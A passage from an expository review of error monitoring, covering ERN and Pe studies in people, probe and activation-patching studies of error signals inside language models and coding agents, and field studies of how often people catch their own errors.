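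*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* (2015) followed brain activity up to the moment people reported their errors, which they did as soon as they noticed them, without waiting for a prompt. After a wrong response, a signal grew over the same part of the scalp as the Pe, and its rate of growth predicted how soon they reported the error. The signal behaved much like the running total in the drift-diffusion model, with people reporting the error when it reached a bound.

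### Knowing that a response is wrong without knowing the right one

These experiments do not show whether awareness of an error requires the ERN. Dumsky and colleagues tested this with errors that people could recognise without knowing the correct answer. Di Gregorio and colleagues (2018), from the same group, had earlier found a Pe without an ERN after such errors, but had not asked participants whether they noticed them.

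The 33 participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys according to the middle letter. The six outer letters were identical and always belonged to a different key from the middle letter. The experimenters told participants that the key for the outer letters was therefore always wrong. On two-thirds of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter after 133 or 250 milliseconds. On the rest, the pattern appeared from the start instead of a middle letter.

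Suppose the outer letters belong to the left key and the middle letter is missing. The correct key could be the middle one or the right one, and the participant cannot know which. But a participant who presses the left key on impulse is certainly wrong. After each trial, participants reported whether their response was correct, wrong, or they were unsure.

The main analysis covers the 21 participants who reported more than 40% of these certain errors. The other 12 reported fewer. The voltages below are differences from correct responses, in microvolts. They include only errors that participants reported and guesses that they marked as unsure.

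| | Outer letters' key, middle letter shown | Outer letters' key, no middle letter | Another key, no middle letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as an error | 84% | 82% | 3% |
| ERN | −1.25 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Pe | 2.75 | 2.43 | 1.54 |

Participants reported the certain errors about as often without a middle letter as with one. Without the letter, these errors produced a Pe of similar size but no detectable ERN. Participants marked 93% of their guesses between the other two keys as "unsure". Those guesses still produced a Pe, perhaps because each had a 50% chance of being wrong, or because people privately took some of them for errors and others for correct responses.

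Dumsky and colleagues conclude that people have two systems for monitoring errors. One, which produces the ERN, compares the response with a representation of the right answer. The other, which produces the Pe and leads to awareness, can use any sign that something is wrong, including a rule about which responses are never right. In the invoice example, an agent could use the rule that nothing in the `quote` folder affects invoices to detect that its edit to `quote/tax.py` was wrong, even if it had not identified the right file to change.

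The result fits the conflict theory of the ERN, because a response cannot compete if nothing on the screen activates it. But it rules out response conflict as the only source of awareness, unless some conflict remained between the other keys. Evidence from brain injury also supports the idea of separate systems. Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, found that patients with damage to the front part of the anterior cingulate had impaired rapid monitoring but could still report their errors.

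The table makes the separation look cleaner than it is. No response was correct when the middle letter was missing, so Dumsky and colleagues used correct trials from the 133-millisecond condition for comparison. The certain errors did show a small negative difference when compared with correct trials from the 250-millisecond condition, although the guesses showed the same difference. The test of whether removing the letter affected the ERN and the Pe differently also just missed significance (p = 0.054).

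The 12 people outside the main analysis caught a similar share of their errors when the middle letter was visible. When it was missing, they caught few and their Pe was smaller. They may have relied on knowing the right answer and made little use of the rule. Dumsky and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small group.

The Pe can even follow a correct response. In *Right but Still Lousy*, Löschner and Steinhauser (2025) had 24 people play a two-stage version of rock, paper, scissors. Participants saw the opponent's gesture, chose between two pairs of gestures, and then chose one gesture from that pair. If the opponent showed rock, the good pair was rock and paper, which allowed a win, and the bad pair was rock and scissors, which allowed a draw at best. Someone who chose the bad pair and then rock had made the right second choice but could only draw.

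A correct second choice after an initial error produced a Pe of 3.8 microvolts and no ERN, versus a Pe of 10.3 microvolts when the second choice was wrong. The second choice came more than two seconds after the first, so the Pe was unlikely to be a delayed reaction to the initial error. Löschner and Steinhauser therefore interpret the Pe as an evaluation of the whole task's outcome.

### Slower after an error

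People usually respond more slowly on the trial after an error. The common explanation is that they become more careful. In the drift-diffusion model, this means moving the bounds further apart, which should also make the next response more accurate.

The evidence that noticing an error improves later performance is weak. In the experiment by Kirschner and colleagues, people slowed by about 12 milliseconds after errors they had noticed and did not slow reliably after errors they had missed. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points after noticed errors and 5 after unnoticed ones, but neither gain was statistically reliable once the analysis controlled for other influences. One earlier study found better accuracy only after noticed errors, while another found that awareness made no difference.

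Löschner and Steinhauser found that people did not slow down after a wrong first choice within their two-stage task. They made errors on 14% of second choices after a wrong first choice, compared with 4% after a correct one. The second choice may simply have been harder after a wrong first choice, because people then had to copy the opponent's gesture instead of picking the one that differed from it.

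Post-error slowing may also have less to do with errors than its name suggests. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Event-Related Potentials for Post-Error and Post-Conflict Slowing*, asked 16 people to press a button when a circle appeared, unless an X replaced it. The average response time was 370 milliseconds after an ordinary trial, 415 after a failure to stop and 404 after a successful stop. Response times after failed and successful stops did not differ reliably, so much of the slowing could be a reaction to any rare or demanding event. Yeung and Summerfield also accept that part of the slowing occurs because rare events are distracting.

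People may also slow down after an error because checking the last response competes with making the next one. Rabbitt found that people detected fewer errors when the next stimulus came soon after a response, and that they responded more slowly to that stimulus after an error. If so, monitoring causes the delay, which doesn't necessarily improve the next decision.

Studies disagree about which brain signal is associated with slowing after an error. Chang and colleagues found a larger Pe, but not a larger ERN, on errors followed by a slower response. Kirschner and colleagues compared individuals and found that people whose ERN differed more between noticed and unnoticed errors also slowed more after noticed ones. They found no such link with the Pe.

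### Watching someone or something else err

People's brains also respond when they see another person make an error. Somon and colleagues review experiments in which one participant watched another do a flanker or similar task. About 230 to 250 milliseconds after seeing an error, observers showed a negative wave in much the same place as the ERN. In some studies, a positive wave resembling the Pe followed. The negative wave's estimated source is in the same part of the brain as the ERN's.

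The main difference is that the brain responds later to someone else's error than to one's own. The ERN peaks about 80 milliseconds after a person's own error, but an observer has no internal copy of the movement command and must first see the result and interpret it. A similar negative wave appears about 250 milliseconds after people get negative feedback on their own performance. Detecting someone else's error therefore resembles what Sellen called outcome-based detection more than sensing one's own slip.

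Errors by machines produce similar waves in people who watch them. Participants in these studies watched computer programs, virtual characters or devices that turned the participants' brain signals into commands. In most of the studies, a further negative wave appeared 400 to 550 milliseconds after the error. Somon and colleagues compare it to the N400, a wave that typically follows a word that makes no sense in its sentence.

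These experiments are only a rough guide to how well people supervise automation. Either the systems moved in ways an observer could anticipate, or the participants had to move or imagine moving, but many real automated systems have no visible movement. Responses to bad outcomes are also weaker when people feel less responsible for them and when their minds wander. Supervising a reliable machine for hours makes both more likely.

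### From button presses to longer tasks

All of these tasks divide behaviour into separate trials, with responses that usually take less than a second. Yeung and Summerfield doubt that the principles will extend to longer activities, such as cycling on a winding road, where the rider constantly adjusts the handlebars and brakes. Theories of monitoring after a decision assume that there is a moment when the decision ends and its evaluation begins, but there is no such moment in the cyclist's steering. They add that actions also serve larger goals, so a left turn may be a finished decision in itself but only a provisional step towards a destination.

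The two-stage game partly answers this objection, because the Pe depended on more than the latest response. But the task is still very short, with two choices a few seconds apart and complete rules that participants had practised.

The errors are also mostly slips, in which the person knows which key goes with which letter but presses the wrong one. Klein and colleagues report that healthy people usually notice 90% or more of their errors in flanker tasks. They contrast this with errors of planning or judgement, which people often miss because they have misunderstood the situation and act with high confidence. The high detection rates in the laboratory are therefore weak evidence of how often a person would notice a wrong diagnosis.

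The recording method is better suited to slips, because averaging the voltage requires many similar errors, each with a known starting point. A programmer who blames the wrong function for a faulty invoice may reach that conclusion over several minutes of reading, and the researcher would have no button press to use for aligning the recordings.

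## Measurements inside language models that have erred

Researchers with access to a language model's activations can record every one exactly, rerun the same text as often as they like, and change chosen activations to see how the output responds. They also do not need a button press to line up their recordings. This makes it easier to test for an internal error signal in a model than in a person wearing electrodes. The clearest results so far come from short answers to quiz questions, and it is uncertain how far they apply to long agent tasks.

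### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each list. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but never the other way, so the activations at any token depend only on the text up to that point.

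A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list and estimates, for example, the probability that the answer just written is wrong. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into that probability. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test the probe on others. As a control, they can refit it with the labels shuffled, which should bring its AUROC down to about 0.5.

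An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by comparing three runs. Suppose a model correctly rejects "Lyon" as the capital of France. Researchers first run the text normally and save the activations. In the second run, they replace the input for "Lyon" with an average over many answers, which removes the information the model needs to reject it. In the third run, they make the same replacement but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer. If the model rejects the answer again, the restored activations were sufficient to produce the rejection.

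Ablation tests whether a model needs certain activations to catch its errors. Researchers replace those activations, usually with their average over many examples, and leave the rest unchanged. If the model still catches its errors, either it does not use those activations or it has the same information elsewhere.

### A second look at a trivia answer

Kumaran and colleagues applied all three methods to test whether language models have a second-order error signal. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, they showed the model the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer was correct. In a third prompt, they added the model's verdict and asked for the correct answer. The model received no outside feedback.

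Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. This gives a d′ of 1.67, so the model could distinguish its errors from its correct answers fairly well. But its criterion for reporting an error was 1.34, even stricter than the strict detector in the earlier example of 200 steps. (Kumaran and colleagues give it as −1.34 because they count accepting a correct answer as the hit.)

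Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the last. It flagged about 540 of its 1,764 errors and changed nearly all of those answers. It also changed 27% of the wrong answers that it had just accepted. People likewise correct some errors without noticing them, but repeating the question may have prompted some of Gemma's changes. Only about a third of the wrong answers that Gemma changed became right.

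Gemma was much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. For 1,929 of the questions, Kumaran and colleagues had another model write false answers. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the unrelated ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same set of questions. It could answer most of these questions correctly, whereas its own errors fall on the questions where its knowledge is missing or wrong, so the difference need not mean that it favours its own work. When Gemma errs, the same gap or mistake in its knowledge affects both its answer and its check, which in Fleming and Daw's terms share noise.

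The probes read the activations at the line break immediately after the answer, when the model has processed the question and the answer but not the request to verify the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

| What the researchers predicted | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Best combination of outward signals | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict, all answers | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
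| Gemma's verdict, wrong answers only | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether Gemma changed a wrong answer | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer became right | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The AUROC of 0.99 measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict on its own answer, including the many times when Gemma wrongly accepted an error, not how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Gemma's verdict was largely settled before the question came, and it was often wrong.

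The last row shows how well the activations predict which errors the model can fix. An AUROC of 0.61 is weak, but the outward signals did no better than guessing. Kumaran and colleagues also estimated Gemma's knowledge of each question by sampling 20 answers. The probe still improved the predictions after they accounted for this estimate, so it was not simply picking out topics that Gemma knew well.

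Probes may need refitting for each kind of task. A probe fitted to predict Gemma's verdicts on trivia scored only 0.59 on a task about whether one statement follows from another, though a probe fitted on that task scored 0.93 on trivia. The probes for fixable errors did not transfer in either direction.

Kumaran and colleagues then intervened on 1,000 questions:

| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.2 |
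| Answer replaced by an average | 0.09 |
| Same, with the last answer token restored at layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Same, with the line break restored at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Same, with the last token of the prompt restored at layer 35 | 1.25 |
| Only the line break ablated | about 1.2 |
| Only the last answer token ablated, layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Both ablated, layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity, but ablating it alone had almost no effect, so it was sufficient but not necessary. Ablating both the line break and the answer token did more damage than ablating the answer token alone, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping copies of the judgement. Restoring the token just after the line break recovered nothing, even though the verdict could be decoded there with a probe. A designer using only probes could not have told these positions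 apart.

The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another family, on 3,500 questions. The model flagged about half of its errors, with a d′ of 1.63, and its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. The probe predicted its verdicts with an AUROC of 0.96 and successful corrections with 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the outward signals. Restoring the line break recovered about 70% of the lost sensitivity. As before, ablating it alone made no difference.

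### Confidence formed before the request

The choice of the line break came from a companion study, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, in which Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model works out its confidence when someone requests it or has already done so by the end of its answer. They took the typical difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at various points in Gemma. Adding it at the line break, in layers 21 to 25, raised or lowered the confidence that the model later stated, but adding it at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses the answer's first word, had no effect.

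The researchers also copied line-break activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the stated confidence in an unrelated high-confidence answer, and copying in the other direction raised it. When the researchers blocked the final position's direct access to the question and answer, the stated confidence changed no more than in a control condition. Blocking its access to the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of cases, roughly twice the control rate. The model therefore seems to compute its confidence after answering and retrieve it when asked.

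That judgement reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. This supports the view that Gemma's evaluation of an answer is partly separate from generating it, as in the second-order model. However, Gemma's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.71.

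Magistral Small, one of the models in the study, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Patching and exchanging activations again located confidence information at the line break after the final answer. Ablating the line break had little effect, apparently because tokens throughout the reasoning also held copies of that information. The mechanism can therefore still work after a stretch of reasoning, but the researchers tested it only after the final answer, not after each step.

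### Checking a sum by matching digits

An internal check can also compare the wrong things. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers put a wrong number in the sum, the conclusion, or both, and had the models judge whether the solution was valid.

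All four models could complete the sums correctly every time. Yet when 16 appeared in both places, they often accepted it. The weakest, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, judged about 60% of pairs correctly when the error was in one place and only 12% when it was in both. (Each pair consisted of a faulty solution and a correct one, and the model had to judge both correctly.)

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to what they call consistency heads, attention heads that respond when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion. They patched the activations of six such heads from a problem with mismatched numbers into one where the same error appeared twice. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. Patching six other heads did not have this effect.

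The models calculated the right sum, but too late. The matching took place in the middle layers, while a probe could read the correct result only in higher layers. Copying activations from layer 22 back into layer 1 raised Qwen's accuracy on the repeated errors by about 81 percentage points.

The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and are far weaker than those in current agents, so the error rates are out of date. The mechanism is still a clear case of Norman's "window" problem, in which the comparator checks the wrong thing. An agent could make up for a late calculation by writing the result into its context. If it writes down a recomputed invoice total, even the lowest layers can compare it with the printed total at the next step.

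### Checking a word against what the model was about to say

None of these checks compares an action with an intention. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) comes closest to doing so. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had Claude models read a sentence and reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident.

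A model could reach that conclusion just by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" did not fit. To rule this out, Lindsey repeated the test but added an internal representation of bread to the model's activations before the forced reply. The text was identical, but the model more often claimed the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for it. Adding the representation after the reply did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the reply. That state might serve as a record of what the model was about to say.

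The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study. Lindsey describes this kind of self-awareness as highly unreliable and dependent on context. In a related test, the same two models detected a concept added to their activations only about 20% of the time, even at the best layer and strength.

This check could in principle catch a slip. If random sampling picks `quote` when the model favoured `invoice`, the earlier activations still hold information about `invoice`. But a real slip is harder to catch than "bread", because the wrong word was also plausible and the model may have represented both. The experiment showed that a model tends to accept a word that was already active. The check also cannot catch a mistake such as the wrong invoice diagnosis, because the diagnosis was the intended output.

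### How close this comes to the ERN and the Pe

The judgement at the line break functions more like the Pe than the ERN. Like the Pe in Steinhauser and Yeung's experiments, the probe's score is graded and follows the strength of the verdict. Both signals can also accompany an error that the person or model cannot correct. Participants in the experiment by Dumsky and colleagues knew that a key was wrong without knowing the right one, and Gemma flagged many answers that it then failed to fix.

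The ERN seems to depend on some representation of the correct response. Its closest counterpart is the test with forced words, because the model's verdict depended on what it was ready to say. The resemblance is still loose, since Lindsey's models gave a verdict only when asked, and nobody has shown that they produce a similar signal spontaneously when they make their own slips.

Timing is harder to compare. The model's judgement appears at the first token after the answer, before anyone asks for it, and the brain signals also arise without outside feedback. But a model's layers do not correspond to milliseconds. Evidence of an error also keeps building while a person waits, which does not happen in a model during a pause between tokens.

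The causal evidence is stronger for models than for the Pe. Experimenters can make people more or less likely to report errors and observe the Pe, but they cannot insert one person's Pe into another trial, whereas they could do almost exactly that in Gemma. The failure of ablation at the line break roughly parallels the finding that the patients with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex could still report their errors, since the report must have had another route in both cases.

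### Probes at the steps of a trajectory

An agent's errors are spread over many steps, and most are not wrong answers to short factual questions. Several studies from 2026 have looked for signals of such errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* reports that probes can detect faulty tool calls, and that probes on the middle layers also detect types of error missing from their training examples. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* found that activations indicate whether a task needs a tool even when the agent fails to act accordingly. Both studies examine a single decision about a tool, so they closely resemble the trivia experiment.

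*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) recorded two models' complete attempts at 1,231 programming tasks, with a median of 52 steps per attempt, and ran the tests after every edit. Probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 at detecting whether the current code passed all its tests, and up to 0.75 at detecting whether an edit had broken something that used to work. They also predicted the state of the code better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

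That last result raises a doubt about the others, because a signal about code the agent has not yet written cannot be detecting an error in that code. The model may be planning its edits, as Silva and colleagues suggest, or the probe may be detecting the task's difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) gives a reason to take the second explanation seriously, since it reports a probe that predicted whether a model's program would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84, before the model had written any of it.

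*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the second task as a likely failure gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts without examining any of them. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all ten attempts the same score. Such a predictor can help decide which task should get more computing time, but it cannot detect that an agent's current attempt has gone wrong.

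They then tested probes on attempts from the collection that Silva and colleagues had recorded, comparing only successes and failures on the same task. The average AUROC was about 0.51 for both models. For one model, the data made a true value above roughly 0.55 unlikely. The probes themselves were working, since they could identify almost perfectly from the activations which software project the agent was working on.

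The two studies are compatible. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final outcome from at most the first ten turns, while Silva and colleagues asked about the code as it stood at each step. An agent can also make an error at turn 5 and repair it at turn 30, in which case a perfect error detector would predict failure poorly. But Silva and colleagues did not compare attempts at the same task, so it is unclear how much of their 0.83 reflects task difficulty.

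Some information about the individual run does emerge later. In another set of trajectories, predictors that used the visible text and actions rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, which suggests that this approach may not work well for monitoring the best agents.

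A different approach is to wait until a run has failed and then look for the step responsible. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had small models read transcripts of failed runs by other systems. Probes on the small models' activations picked the right step in 37–48% of short transcripts and 18–29% of long ones. Asking the same models directly gave at best 24% on short transcripts and 18% on long ones. But much stronger commercial models reached 43–52% and 25–39% when asked directly, so a probe on a small model offers little advantage over asking a stronger model. The task is also easier than monitoring a live run, because an error is already known to exist and the model only has to choose the most suspicious step.

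It is not obvious which step a probe should flag. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes between the first invalid step in a line of reasoning, from which the model may still recover, and the step after which it no longer does. Identifying the latter depends on how the model would have continued from each point. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) warns of a separate problem with test material. When a model may have seen the problems in training, a probe can partly detect memorised answers instead of tracking whether the reasoning is correct.

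None of these studies repeats the full trivia experiment, with its verdict, probe and intervention, after each action an agent takes. The results support a readable signal for some tool calls and for the state of the code, but not the assumption that the judgement Gemma forms after a trivia answer recurs with similar strength throughout a trajectory.

### When errors are rare

Even a strong signal would face a further problem, because most steps in a good agent's trajectory are correct. Suppose that 1% of steps are wrong and that an alarm catches 80% of the wrong steps and fires on 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 steps there are 10 errors, and the alarm catches 8. It also fires on about 50 of the 990 good steps. Only 8 of the 58 alarms are real, or about 14%. In general,

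share of alarms that are real = (hits × error rate) / (hits × error rate + false alarms × (1 − error rate))

This hypothetical alarm is better than the probes on coding trajectories. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, it has an AUROC of about 0.96. The table shows what weaker detectors would achieve at the same 5% false-alarm rate and 1% error rate.

| AUROC | Errors caught | Share of alarms that are real |
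|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 80% | 14% |
| 0.83 | 38% | 7% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 2% |

A detector's flags are less reliable when errors are rare. In the trivia experiment, Gemma flagged 31% of its errors and 2% of its correct answers. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so about 83% of its flags marked real errors. If only 1% of steps were wrong and the two rates stayed the same, about 14% of its flags would mark real errors.

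If 1% of steps contain errors, a detector that catches 80% of them can fire on no more than about 0.8% of good steps if half of its alarms are to be real. Another option is to run the alarm only where errors are common. On a type of step that goes wrong 10% of the time, 64% of the original alarm's warnings would be real, up from 14%.

How an agent responds to an alarm also matters. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested several responses to a probe's warning during reasoning. Prompting the model again, or replacing the previous step, broke correct lines of reasoning about as often as it rescued wrong ones. Generating several continuations and choosing among them was the only response that never broke a correct line. If 1% of steps contained errors and an agent rewrote its last edit whenever the original alarm went off, about six in seven rewrites would replace a good edit.

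## Studies of how often people catch their own errors

Estimates of how often people catch their own errors range from 0% to about 90%. The highest come from flanker tasks, in which errors are split-second slips. To study longer work, researchers have listened to people solving problems aloud, recorded typists' keystrokes, collected diaries, watched nurses give out medicines and read pilots' incident reports. Each method misses a different set of errors, which explains much of why the estimates differ.

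### Solving problems aloud

People who think aloud as they work give the researcher a running record of their intentions, much as an agent does when it writes out its reasoning. The record helps the researcher tell slips from mistakes and see when a result starts to bother the person.

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, used this method with people solving two statistics problems. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors (45%), most often because a calculation produced an extreme value. Instructions to check each step after finishing it eliminated nine errors.

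Allwood studied another 16 people in 1984. According to Alexander's summary, they caught 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of execution errors, such as slips in arithmetic, but only 52% of method errors, such as choosing an unsuitable formula.

Allwood sorted the detections into three patterns, which can be illustrated by someone who calculates the average height of a class as 17 metres. In sudden recognition (Allwood's "direct error hypothesis"), the person realises at once that the decimal point is in the wrong place. In error suspicion, the person sees that 17 metres cannot be right but does not yet know why. In a standard check, the person routinely rereads the calculation without having noticed anything odd. These definitions follow Blavier and colleagues. Alexander defines the patterns less consistently and at one point classes the standard check as a sudden form of detection.

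In 1987, Rizzo and colleagues used the same patterns in a study of 16 people who searched a computer database while thinking aloud. In one condition, the difficulty varied over four sessions. In the other, participants looked for a different item in the same record each time. The participants made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097 (86%). The table gives both sets of results as Alexander reports them, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100%.

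| Type of error | Sudden recognition | Suspicion | Standard check | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood: execution errors | 64% | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| Allwood: method errors | 23% | 26% | 5% | 48% |
| Rizzo, varied difficulty: slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Rizzo, varied difficulty: rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Rizzo, varied difficulty: knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
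| Rizzo, same record: slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Rizzo, same record: rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Rizzo, same record: knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

People detected most slips through sudden recognition. They found knowledge-based mistakes more often through suspicion, which arises only after an odd result. Standard checks caught at most 10% of any type of error, perhaps because people working at their own pace on a short problem seldom check their work this way.

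The two studies found different rates of missed mistakes. Allwood's participants missed nearly half of their method errors, whereas Rizzo's missed 14–18% of their mistakes when the difficulty varied, about the same as for slips. One possible reason is that a database returns a result for every query, so a faulty plan soon produces something the user can question. An unsuitable statistical formula, by contrast, can produce a plausible number.

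Rizzo and colleagues suggested that people miss slips when planning takes up most of their attention. Their participants detected errors better with practice, as they learned to use the feedback and to specify what they intended.

Neither study provides much evidence about lapses. Rizzo and colleagues combined them with slips, and so did Reason when he averaged these and similar results to conclude that people detect 86% of skill-based errors. Alexander objects that this average may hide a large difference between slips and lapses. Allwood's figures support the objection. Execution errors made up 62% of the total, method errors 21% and skipped steps 9%. If these are shares of all the errors, people caught only about a quarter of the remaining 17%, and more than half of that 17% were skipped steps.

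### What typists notice

Computers can record every keystroke, so researchers can count nearly all typing errors. In 2010, the psychologists Logan and Crump used a program that secretly corrected some of typists' errors and inserted errors into words they had typed correctly. *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing* recounts that the typists based their reports on what appeared on the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and not reporting corrected ones. But their typing slowed only after errors they had really made.

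This suggests that skilled typing involves two loops. An outer loop chooses the words and checks them on the screen, while an inner loop turns each word into keystrokes and monitors the fingers. These loops resemble Norman's separate comparators for different levels of an action. In the experiment, the outer loop had the right reference (the intended word), but the program gave it false feedback.

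The result also bears on the dispute over why people slow down after an error. If people slowed only because errors surprise them, the typists should have slowed after inserted errors as well as their own, since both are unexpected.

Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected 14,841 errors from 136 people. Participants heard seven- or eight-letter words, had 1.8 seconds to type each one, and could see their typing on the screen. After each word, they said whether they had made an error, including any they had corrected. They reported 69% of their errors in the first experiment and 68% in the second.

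That is well below the 90% typical of flanker tasks. The short deadline may have left typists little time to look at the screen. Pinet and Nozari also chose uncommon words to make the task harder, so some of the missed errors may have been misspellings that the typist believed to be correct. Those would be mistakes, which typists could not detect from the feel of their keystrokes or by looking at the screen.

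Typists also corrected some errors without reporting them. In the first experiment, they used the backspace key on 900 of the words with errors but reported no error in 173 of these. They may have pressed the wrong yes or no button carelessly, so in the second experiment participants had to type out their answers. They still denied making an error in 394 of the 3,817 words with errors where they had used backspace. When then asked directly whether they had tried to correct anything, they said no in 241 of these cases.

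Forgetting is another possible explanation for the unreported corrections, but their positions within words do not support it. People remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so forgotten corrections should have clustered in the middle of words, and the unreported ones did not. Pinet and Nozari conclude that typists can correct errors without being aware of it.

This is a problem for Logan's view that a typist repairs a word by consciously reissuing the command for it. Pinet and Nozari discuss an alternative, in which an error signal makes the system replace the wrong letter with the next most active one. This local switch would not need the outer loop. It would work well when the right letter was a close competitor, as in the conflict model, but it could not repair a badly chosen word.

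The detection rate therefore depends on whether researchers count reports or corrections. Adding the unreported corrections would raise the two rates to about 74% and 71%. In the second experiment, participants also made the opposite error, claiming 825 times to have attempted a correction when they had not touched the backspace key.

### Diaries of everyday errors

Diaries cover a much wider range of activities than laboratory tasks. In *Detection of Everyday Errors*, 75 people recorded the errors they made during the day and how they noticed them. Alexander gives the share of errors noticed in each way.

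| How the person discovered the error | Share of all errors |
|---|---|
| An unexpected outcome | 39.5% |
| A reminder or search of memory (lapses) | 26.2% |
| Another person | 15.6% |
| The action itself | 11.2% |
| A limiting function, such as a lock that would not turn | 7.6% |

Leaving out lapses, which Sellen analysed no further, an unexpected outcome revealed just over half of the errors. Another person revealed about a fifth.

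The figure for the action itself looks low beside the laboratory results, in which people suddenly recognised 64–82% of their slips. Part of the difference comes from how the studies categorise detection. Sellen pointed out that Allwood's patterns describe how people behave when they find an error but do not identify what they compared. A person who suddenly recognises a wrong number may have felt a finger hit the wrong key, which is action-based detection, or seen the number on the screen, which is outcome-based.

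People also leave many errors out of their diaries. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week. The participants in Pinet and Nozari's second experiment each made more than 100 errors while typing 600 words. That task encouraged errors, but few people would stop to write down every wrong key they corrected within a second. People are probably least likely to record the slips they catch from the action itself.

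A diary also cannot show how often people miss their errors, because it contains only errors the diarist found out about. Sellen's proportions describe how people notice the errors they catch.

### Nurses under observation and pilots' reports

The lowest detection rate comes from a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander describes. An observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who had noticed none of them. Omitted doses were the most common error, at 37%. Errors were unlikely to be discovered later, because nurses updated patients' records from a medication card without comparing the card with the doctor's original order. If a patient then did badly, staff tended to blame the illness or the drug.

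The zero is less damning than it sounds because Barker's categories cover only what patients received or failed to receive. A nurse who picked up the wrong bottle and put it back would not have added to the count. But the study does show how few errors official reports can include. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 medication errors a year, and its staff had filed 36 reports.

Aviation has a much better supply of reports. Pilots in the United States can report incidents confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and if they do so within ten days, they usually avoid a fine for breaking a rule unintentionally. Alexander read 1,091 reports about passenger flights and used the 245 that described a specific crew error and how someone detected it. Two researchers classified each report independently and settled disagreements by discussion. Alexander and Nadine Sarter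 published the analysis in a journal in 2000.

The sample contained 49 slips, 101 lapses and 94 mistakes. In one slip, a captain understood an instruction to descend to 8,000 feet but set 3,000. In one lapse, a captain who had meant to level off at 10,000 feet became distracted and kept climbing. One mistake led to a very hard landing because the captain was waiting for automatic height announcements that do not come when the aircraft descends too fast.

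| Who detected the error | All errors | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 24% | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| The other pilot | 19% | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 53% | 60% | 52% | 56% |
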